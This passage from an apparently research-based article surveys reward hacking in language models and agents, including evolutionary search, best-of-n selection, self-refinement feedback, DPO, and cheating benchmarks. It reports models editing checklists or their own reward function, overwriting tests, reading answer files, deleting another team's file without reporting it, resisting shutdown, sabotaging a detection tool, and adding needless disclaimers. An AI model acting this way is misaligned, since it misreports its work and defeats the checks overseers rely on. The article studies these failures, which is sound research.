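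It does not prevent all of them. The mathematicians had described their problems in words, and the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers despite an explicit instruction. Sometimes, though, the model lacks the relevant information. OpenEvolve's default prompt asks for improvements to the program without mentioning the locked regions, so the model that edited locked code may not have been told that it was locked. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may violate a constraint if the penalty is smaller than the gain. It advises increasing the penalty substantially and, if the behaviour persists, adding explicit instructions to the problem description.

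To prevent reward hacking by restraint alone, the language model would have to propose almost no exploits. Forty runs of 200 steps produce 8,000 programs. If the model proposed a winning exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one among them would be about 55%.

Once an exploit is in the database, its high score makes it a likely parent, and the model receives it as a good example to improve on. In the worst of the scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit.

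A language model's knowledge of the goal may be more useful for selecting programs than for proposing changes to them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each program that passes the evaluator and judges whether it solves the problem. Programs flagged as hacks cannot become parents. The second agent's judgement is also a proxy, so a program could pass by looking legitimate, but a hack now has to pass both checks.

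More capable systems also have more ways to cheat. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), language models evolve the software around another model, and they can see the expected answers to validation tasks and use the web. The researchers had to guard against models passing protected answers to the system under test, looking up benchmark answers online and evading the safeguard against those searches. They kept the scoring code in a separate part of the system that the models making the changes could not write to.

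### Where the exploits come from

These cases show that evolutionary selection can preserve and spread a reward hack without updating a language model's weights. RL may still have played a part, however. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro to propose changes, and Oved and colleagues used gpt-5-mini. Developers normally use RL in the final stage of training commercial models like these, so a model could have learned a hack then and proposed it during an evolutionary run.

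*Frontis-MA1* (2026) used RL to train models to solve machine-learning problems, and some of the models learned to randomly shuffle the sample answer file and submit it as a solution. In response, the project added an AI judge that checked the code before it ran and gave detected hacks a negative reward. The project also uses evolutionary search to improve programs after training. If a shuffled answer file turned up in that search, selection would explain why it survived, but the model might have written it because of RL.

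The numerical exploits are less vulnerable to this objection, since a sensible search program can find a gap in the evaluator that the program's author knew nothing about. For exploits such as a redefined list or a disabled detector, researchers would have to examine the model's proposals separately from the selection. They could count how often a model writes an exploit when it sees only the task description. Oved and colleagues independently sampled 8,000 programs per task in this way and applied the same checks to them, but they do not report how many contained exploits. Even that count would include the effect of habits from the model's earlier RL, which an experiment can exclude only by using a proposing model that was never trained with RL.

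## Experiments on language models without reinforcement learning

A language model can start reward hacking without any RL step if someone selects among its outputs, gives it feedback in its input, trains it on preference pairs or trains it to imitate hacks. Researchers have tried all four methods, but many started with models that had already been through RL, so the results may partly depend on that earlier training.

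### Choosing the best of many outputs

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case because it doesn't change the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested it on a version of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, that had been trained without RL, using only text prediction and supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The researchers used 12,600 of its responses to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the true reward. The proxies were much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of the larger reward model's judgements. In some runs, the researchers corrupted a quarter of these judgements to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

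With some proxies, average true reward rose with *n*, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Selection alone produced this reward hacking, as the model had no RL training. However, the "true" reward was also a learned model's score, so the experiment measures how far a small evaluator departs from a larger one, and people might not agree with either.

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because they have correct answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained on human preferences. They kept the answer that a reward model scored highest and checked whether it was correct. They also tested a remedy called caution, which lowers the scores of unusual responses. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples, then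 the accuracy with 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

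On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing among 512 answers with the reward model almost guaranteed a wrong one. Caution works by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unusual, so its error $\alpha(x,y)$ indicates how far to distrust the score. Selection then uses

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

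where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues trained this network only on GSM8K, but it also helped on the other two sets.

The reward model looks poor in the last column. Caution alone, which ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical response, had a higher best accuracy than the reward model on all three sets. The steep falls are therefore due to a weak proxy as well as a large search, and they might be much smaller with a better reward model.

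### How far selection can go

Best-of-n can return only what the model would sometimes write anyway. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a comparison of hacking through weights, selection and prompts, cites a bound on how far it can move the model's output distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 512 samples, this is about 5.2. If 1% of a model's responses are exploits, moving all the probability onto them requires a divergence of only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so a limit on divergence rules out very rare exploits but still allows moderately rare ones.

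Filtering out bad responses before ranking the rest does not necessarily help. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard responses a safety model rejects and return the highest-scoring one that remains. If 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

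The arithmetic is the same as for rare exploits in general. Wachi and colleagues add that the average accuracy of the filter and the reward model is a poor measure of this risk. They construct cases in which both average errors are arbitrarily small, but a large enough number of samples still makes an unsafe choice nearly certain. The risk depends on whether the reward model gives very high scores to the few responses that the filter misjudges. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that a reward model's accuracy on standard tests may not predict how well it works in best-of-n.

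### When to stop sampling

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general, because true reward can also rise, fall and rise again. For example, suppose that a response's true reward equals its proxy percentile, written as a fraction, up to the 90th percentile, is zero from there to the 99.9th, and is 1 above that. Average true reward is then 0.41 for a single sample, 0.50 for the best of three, about 0.05 for the best of 50, and nearly 1 for the best of 10,000.

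The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. This condition may be common, but a designer would have to check it.

The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the *n* at which true reward stops improving, and sets *n* to that value. It can also tune *soft* best-of-n, which picks one of the *n* candidates at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy score. Every candidate is equally likely when $\lambda$ is zero, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ grows. In one test, the researchers made the proxy wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

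### Feedback in the input

In-context reward hacking can occur without anyone selecting among outputs, because the model revises its own attempts in response to an evaluator's feedback. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with 23 personal essays from college applications. One language model played both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 using a written rubric and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers repeated this in four settings, which varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see.

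Twenty-three hired human annotators also scored the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators read each version, and none scored two versions from the same sequence of revisions. With GPT-3.5 as author and judge, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the rubric's grammar and punctuation item. With GPT-4, the judge still gave scores that were too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

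It is less clear what the author was exploiting. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, shared errors about what makes writing good. But in the same study, a copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a fixed flaw in how the model judges writing, the copy should have scored them too high as well.

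The judge may instead have become more generous because its input showed the author following its advice. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even though the judge still saw at least one. With only 23 essays in each setting, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

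Some work also uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for negative side effects. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement and also made them more toxic. The engagement score does not measure toxicity, whereas the essay experiment compares two scores for the same quality.

### Discovering a hack by reflection

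In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a task, showed them the reward for their attempt and, if it was too low, asked them to reflect on how to do better and try again. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make it look as though it had done research that it had not.

GPT-4o-mini never used the hack in 10,000 separate attempts, but used it in 2% of the sequences with feedback. The extra attempts in each sequence cannot explain the difference, because even if the model hacked once in 10,000 attempts, ten independent attempts would include a hack only about 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o hacked in 0.2% of single attempts. With feedback, the more capable models generally found the hack sooner and more often, and the highest rate was 97%. Feedback alone did not lead either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to edit its own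 reward function, the most serious hack in the set.

These tasks offered no honest way to get a high reward, yet the model was repeatedly prompted to get one. The results are therefore good evidence that feedback can help a model find a hack that ordinary sampling would miss, but they don't show how often a model would choose the hack if honest work also earned a high reward.

McKee-Reid and colleagues call their procedure "in-context reinforcement learning", but the name describes only the type of problem, since no RL algorithm updates the model during the experiment.

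### What newer models do with false feedback

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that no correct program could pass those two. After each attempt, a model saw the result of one failing test and could revise its program. Hidden tests with correct answers measured whether the program worked.

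All six models did worse on the hidden tests after several rounds of feedback than at the start. Claude's programs kept getting worse with this feedback, although they kept improving when the feedback was correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy a wrong test, then often undid the change when it next saw a correct one.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the harmful changes, and its labels matched their own in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, the most common failure was to switch from the original specification to one that made the false test look right. Special code that just returned the expected answer was less common.

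The definition of reward hacking does not require bad faith, so it covers a revised program that passes the visible test but does the real job worse. Some of these revisions look more like misplaced trust than cheating, since a programmer who sees a failing test may reasonably conclude that they misread the problem.

Training on examples of false feedback reduced hacking. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained with RL for coding, the number of hacks fell from 855 to 85. The same model then did slightly worse on a separate coding benchmark, apparently because it had also become less likely to follow correct feedback.

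Feedback can also have a lasting effect if someone stores the result in a prompt. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work. A hack in a prompt affects every later input, while an inflated score in the essay experiment affects only one essay. But a person can read the prompt and restore the old version, which is much harder to do with behavior stored in a model's weights.

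### Training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the weights, but without any trial and error. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

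where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training. The expression falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, lists reward hacking as a drawback of separate reward models but not of methods such as DPO. However, DPO still relies on a proxy, because it fits an implicit reward, $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to a limited set of comparisons that may be biased.

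The formula depends only on how the two responses compare, so the loss can improve while the model gets worse in other ways. Suppose that the original model gives each response a probability of 10%, and training reduces the preferred response to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.58. But the combined probability of all other responses has risen from 80% to 94.5%, and the pair contains no information about whether those responses are any good.

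In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO over-optimises in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the models moved further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell, much as it does in RLHF. It often peaked before the first pass through the training data was complete. The starting models had been trained with supervised learning, so no stage of training used RL.

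Some of this is probably overfitting, which more varied comparisons would reduce, but they would not correct a bias shared by the annotators, such as preferring longer summaries regardless of quality.

In the same year, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed changing the measure of divergence in DPO to penalise large departures from the original model more heavily. They proved that this limits over-optimisation under certain conditions. The guarantee depends on how well the original comparisons cover good responses, so it doesn't help when the dataset has few of them.

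### Learning to hack by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model hacks that appear in its training examples. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues built School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of over 1,000 examples of an assistant exploiting the way someone would evaluate its work. The tasks were small and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on this dataset.

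The fine-tuned models also hacked in new settings. When they could choose their grader, they tended to choose one who knew less, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. GPT-4.1 also developed behaviour with no obvious connection to the training examples, including writing fantasies about dictatorship and trying to avoid shutdown.

Also in 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic continued training pretrained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Some documents described Anthropic's model, Claude, as a frequent reward hacker, and others said that it never hacked. Models trained on the first set became more likely to hack. Further training of the kind that developers normally use removed the most serious behaviours, such as overwriting test functions.

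These experiments show that models can learn to hack from training data, but they don't show that imitation discovers hacks. Someone else had to find the hacks or describe the tendency first. Supervised fine-tuning never calculates whether an example would get a high score, so it would train a model on honest failures just as readily. Documents about an honest model, if anything, push behaviour away from hacking. The fine-tuned models did produce hacks beyond their examples, but they used abilities they already had, and no score selected the new hacks during training.

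Training becomes a search if someone uses a reward to choose the examples. McKee-Reid and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt a series of increasingly serious hacking tasks. At each stage, they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model on its high-reward attempts. They classify this procedure, called expert iteration, as RL because the reward determined what the model imitated.

The researchers compared two ways of generating the attempts. When the model had feedback and several tries, two of three runs produced models that sometimes edited their own reward function on the final task. These models had no feedback at that point and had never been trained on that task. When the model had only one try, no run produced this behaviour. It was very rare even in the two runs where it appeared, but the result suggests a way for a hack found through feedback to become part of a model's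 weights.

### Models with no RL in their past

The main objection to this work is that the reward hacking may come from earlier RL, which could have taught the models to pursue high scores. This objection is weak for the best-of-n and DPO experiments with Pythia. Pythia's developers trained it only to predict text, and later researchers added supervised fine-tuning. The developers' training text was collected by 2020, before text written by RL-trained chatbots became common on the web.

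The objection is much stronger for hacking in context. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the models that edited checklists had all been through RL, and a model trained to please an evaluator may well respond to a score by trying to raise it. Chen and colleagues included one model that comes closer to a control. DeepSeek made R1-Distill 8B by fine-tuning a base model on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with RL, but did not train the smaller model with RL. R1-Distill also got worse when it received false test results, and the researchers counted 61 hacks, compared with 196 after they trained it with RL on programming problems.

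So a model can respond badly to false feedback without having been trained with RL. But R1-Distill was trained to imitate a model that had been, and imitation can pass on hacking. The two counts are also not rates, and the RL-trained version solved more problems to begin with, so it had more correct programs to break.

A better test of in-context hacking would use a model that had neither been through RL nor been trained on the outputs of one that had. A base model would probably not follow a request to improve its work, but researchers could fine-tune an older one on revisions written by people. They could then show the model its scores in some trials and hide them in others. If it hacked more often when shown the scores, earlier RL could not be the reason. If it did not, the model might be too weak to find the hack, since even GPT-4o-mini found the checklist edit in only 2% of sequences.

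## How often language-model agents cheat in tests, and what reinforcement learning contributes

Most recent measurements of reward hacking concern *agents*, language models that can run commands, read files and use other tools over many steps. Developers train commercial agents heavily with RL, so a high rate of hacking would show that language models hack, but not that they would do so without RL. Rates for the same model also vary widely between tests, which makes it harder to tell what any one rate measures.

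### Two benchmarks

In December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests. Its reward-hacking test looks for agents that exploit weaknesses in an objective or its evaluation without completing the intended task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, hacked in 16.6% to 44.1%.

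Gray Swan's rates include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. The agent did free up the space, so this is closer to a negative side effect than to a reward hack. Some of the rates may therefore mix the two.

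Each task in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, combines an assignment that calls for honest work with an opportunity to cheat, usually through a *honeypot*, a clue that leads to a shortcut. In one task, the agent enters a tournament in which players use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata names a file that contains the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but just noticing its name does not. In other tasks, the shortcut is another candidate's story, a colleague's protein designs or a chess engine.

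A language model checks the record of each run for attempts to cheat, or a classifier checks logged events. Failed attempts count too. The overall rate is the average across ten categories. One of these, sycophancy, involves no act of cheating and instead measures how far an agent's probability estimates move towards the user's opinion.

Overall cheating rates range from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7, but a model's rate in one category is a poor predictor of its rate in another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board-game episodes but in every knowledge-work episode. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but cheated in 62% of mathematical research episodes.

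The ranking also goes out of date quickly. In the results that Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported on 22 September, Astra had the lowest rate, at 48.2%, and Opus 5.5 was not yet included.

### Why one model gets two rates

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 49% (without sycophancy) |
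| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

All four models have higher rates on CheatBench, and the gap may be much larger for Astra. Gray Swan's announcement lists "GPT6-Astra" among the models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 47% on CheatBench. If the two names refer to the same version, its CheatBench rate is at least about five times the rate Gray Swan found.

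Much of this probably comes from the supply of opportunities. An agent's rate is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(\text{finds a shortcut}) \times P(\text{takes it} \mid \text{finds it}).$$

CheatBench deliberately makes the first factor large by planting shortcuts in tasks that are hard to do honestly. Its rates describe how agents behave under those conditions and can't be read as the share of ordinary jobs in which they cheat. The rates could be too low even for those conditions, since an agent may ignore a planted clue and find a shortcut that nobody planned. Phan and colleagues make a similar point about low scores.

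CheatBench also usually doesn't explicitly forbid the cheating it tests for. In the photograph task, the agent is told to get the highest score it can and is expected to infer that reading the coordinates defeats the purpose of a contest in recognising places. Phan and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody lists every form of cheating in advance, and that an explicit ban would turn the test into one of following instructions. Misreading the assignment could explain some cases, but not all. After seven of its protein designs had failed, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then read them in its next command.

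Cheating rates can also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Phan and colleagues mostly used each developer's own harness, but they also tested six models in a general-purpose one. There, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 97% of episodes, up from 42%, while GPT-6 Astra's average rate hardly changed. Muse Spark's weights were the same in both harnesses, so a difference in training can't explain the 55-point increase.

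Small differences between models on either benchmark deserve little weight. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The gap between the best and worst models, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

### Tasks that no one can pass honestly

Both benchmarks need someone or something to judge whether an agent cheated. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this in ImpossibleBench (2025) by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, for example by altering an expected output. A program that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so any program that passes has cheated. On one set of problems drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

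GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on short, self-contained problems when its prompt included an instruction to stop and report a faulty test rather than work around it. The same instruction helped much less on the software projects.

The method gives a clear count, but as with the checklist task, the rate does not measure how often an agent would cheat if honest work could also succeed. Phan and colleagues add that an agent may notice a broken test, fix it and say so, which many programmers would welcome. They therefore avoided tasks that looked impossible.

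*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning problems that can be solved honestly, but plants a shortcut in the public data that is absent from the held-out data. A much higher score on the public data than on the held-out data suggests that an agent used the shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with other detectors on programming tasks where agents could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into their code. A language-model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added little. Held-out tests were much more useful for GenProg's patches, probably because those patches carried no record of an attempt to cheat, as an agent's log often does.

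### When a cheat is scored as a success

Undetected cheating also distorts estimates of what models can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises where the aim is to find a hidden string called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the evaluation's own files. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%.

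Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the American standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of its logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits used different denominators and covered different models, so these numbers don't show that cheating increased a hundredfold. But the differences show that the rate from one audit is a poor guide to how often other agents cheat.

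The evaluation organisation METR encountered a more extreme version of the problem in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

Such a large difference is possible because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles:

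$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $b$ is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that $b$ is 0.5 and that counting cheating runs as successes multiplies the odds of success by ten at every length. The horizon then grows by a factor of $2^{\ln 10/0.5} \approx 24$, from 11.3 hours to about 275, although the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 91%. The 275-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since METR considers its present tasks too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

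Detecting cheating takes a lot of work. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR searched attempts by OpenAI's o3 model for suspiciously high scores. Where staff confirmed a hack, they read every attempt at that type of task and found many more that the search had missed, because most attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On pass-or-fail tasks, they used another model to flag suspicious attempts. Both methods produced many false positives.

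### Evidence that RL produces the habit

None of these rates separates the effect of RL from the effects of the other things that shaped a model. To isolate RL's effect, researchers have to compare models that differ mainly in how much RL they had, or follow a single model through training.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made R1-Zero by applying RL to the base model of its DeepSeek-V3 without supervised fine-tuning first. On identical tool-use tasks, R1-Zero hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because DeepSeek also used some RL on V3, after supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero may have hacked more because of the extra RL, because it wasn't first trained on examples of good conduct, or both.

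Other comparisons are less controlled. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group, set seven models to play chess against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. TIME reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to hack the game only when the researchers prompted them to, while o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 did so unprompted. In one game, o1-preview edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 were among the first language models trained with large-scale RL to reason through problems. The researchers thought this training might be the direct cause of the unprompted hacking, but the two models were also better at finding a way into the file.

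The CheatBench results point in the same direction, with the same difficulty. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer honeypots than later models and took fewer of the shortcuts they found, so the later models' greater skill at finding clues does not fully explain the difference. However, both older models had also been through RL, and GPT-5 cheated in 95% of creative-writing episodes, compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra. In protein design, GPT-5 cheated in only 5% of episodes, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra.

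Experiments on the training process itself give much stronger evidence of what RL contributes. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, in one version by training it further on documents that described them. Anthropic then trained the model with RL on real programming environments with known loopholes. Successful hacks were rare at first and became common as training went on. The study also included ordinary RL runs in the same environments that discouraged hacks. This comparison makes it hard to attribute the change to the programming tasks or to RL as such, because the runs differed in whether hacking was rewarded.

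The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model's misbehaviour spread beyond hacking. The model also began to conceal its aims, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened detection tool. When Anthropic told the model during training that hacking was allowed, this other misbehaviour fell greatly. Strict warnings against hacking made it worse, presumably because a model that hacks despite a warning also learns to ignore warnings.

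In Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Phan and colleagues trained agents in environments they had deliberately made vulnerable. They report that, in simulation, the agents attacked other organisations' systems when this would raise their reward.

Both experiments show that RL can produce the habit, but not that it produced the cheating in commercial agents. An accident reported in the same month comes closer to showing that. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned, without anyone intending it, to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers to collect a reward for honesty.

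### What RL has to work with

In the November 2025 experiment, the model knew about the hacks before RL began. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that a model hacks with probability $p$, that a hack always earns a reward of 1, and that honest work earns it with probability $q$. The average reward is $p + (1-p)q$. If $z$ is the log-odds of hacking, the slope that a policy-gradient method climbs is

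$$\frac{d}{dz}\left[p + (1-p)q\right] = p(1-p)(1-q).$$

The slope is positive when $q$ is below 1, so training pushes the model towards the hack. But the slope is close to zero when $p$ is tiny, and RL can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries. In this mathematical model, reaching a hack rate of 1 in 10 takes about eleven times as long starting from 1 in 1,000 as it does starting from 1 in 100.

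The formula also contains $1-q$, which is large when honest work usually fails. A model should therefore learn to hack fastest on hard tasks with loopholes, and hardly at all on easy ones.

RL and a model's existing tendencies can both contribute to hacking. Pretraining on human writing and code can teach a model a way to cheat, a prompt or a stray example can make the model more likely to use it, and RL can turn a rare response into a usual one. RL also restricts what a model goes on to try. In experiments that trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters to move around small grid worlds, the models could already find a rewarding but unsafe strategy at the start, and they settled on it before they had discovered the safe one. Using larger models, changing the prompts and encouraging exploration did not change this.

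Behavior learned through reinforcement learning can also pass to later models through fine-tuning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which models learned in training to mention creatures such as goblins, apparently because this raised their reward. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several models became fixated on creatures. A researcher who looked only at this fine-tuning would have seen imitation and missed the reward that apparently led to the behavior.

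### Prompts, tasks and the rest of training

Supervised fine-tuning can also strengthen a model's tendency to hack rewards, as the *School of Reward Hacks* experiments showed. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that models fine-tuned to exploit low-harm tasks became much more likely to exploit tasks where the harm was serious. A model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers judged that 88% of those with a loophole worked as intended. Without base-model controls, such results don't show that the tendency can start without RL.

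Prompt wording can also change the rate, though not reliably. In the Cybench study, a strict prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the anti-cheating prompts. With only 23 tasks per model and prompt, one extra cheat moves a model's rate by over four percentage points, so some of those increases may be due to chance. The remaining cheats shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

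MIRI reproduces hacking rates that METR measured in 2025 with several versions of a prompt. The original version led to hacking in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged, "Please do not reward hack" gave 70%, and a request to use only methods the designer probably intended gave 95%. These rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per prompt, and samples that small could easily produce these differences by chance. The results therefore don't show that asking for the intended method makes hacking more common, but the rate stayed at 70% or higher with every request.

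The wording of a task can affect how often agents cheat, even when it doesn't mention cheating. In one chess task, the original instruction was to beat the best current chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed this to demonstrating chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. Using an engine is arguably a reasonable way to follow the original instruction.

This sensitivity to the prompt is weak evidence at best against RL as the cause. RL explains why the agent was ready to cheat, even if the prompt can explain why it cheated on one occasion and not another. The chess example does suggest, however, that some of the behavior counted as cheating is a misunderstanding of the task and needs no explanation from training.

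Differences between RL-trained models are harder to explain with any simple account. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a cyber test or does something the rules forbid. It uses a language-model monitor that may miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. The institute concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal, as does capability. The contrast is sharper in CheatBench, where Claude Opus 5 cheated in 49% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 11%, averaged over the nine categories other than sycophancy.

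Anthropic is very unlikely to have achieved this by giving up RL. More probably, it closed loopholes in its training environments, penalised hacks or trained the model on better examples, but outsiders cannot tell which. If so, the amount of RL matters less than what it rewards. The November 2025 experiment is consistent with this: RL produced a habit of hacking in environments that rewarded it, but not when the researchers discouraged it.

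### What a finished model can reveal about its training

A benchmark of finished agents can show that they hack, under which conditions, and whether a new version hacks less. It can't identify the cause, because every agent compared has had RL and the agents also differ in pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, size and harness. Adding more commercial models would not help. Unless the comparison includes a model without RL, even perfectly measured hacking rates would be consistent with RL explaining nearly all of the hacking or rather little of it.

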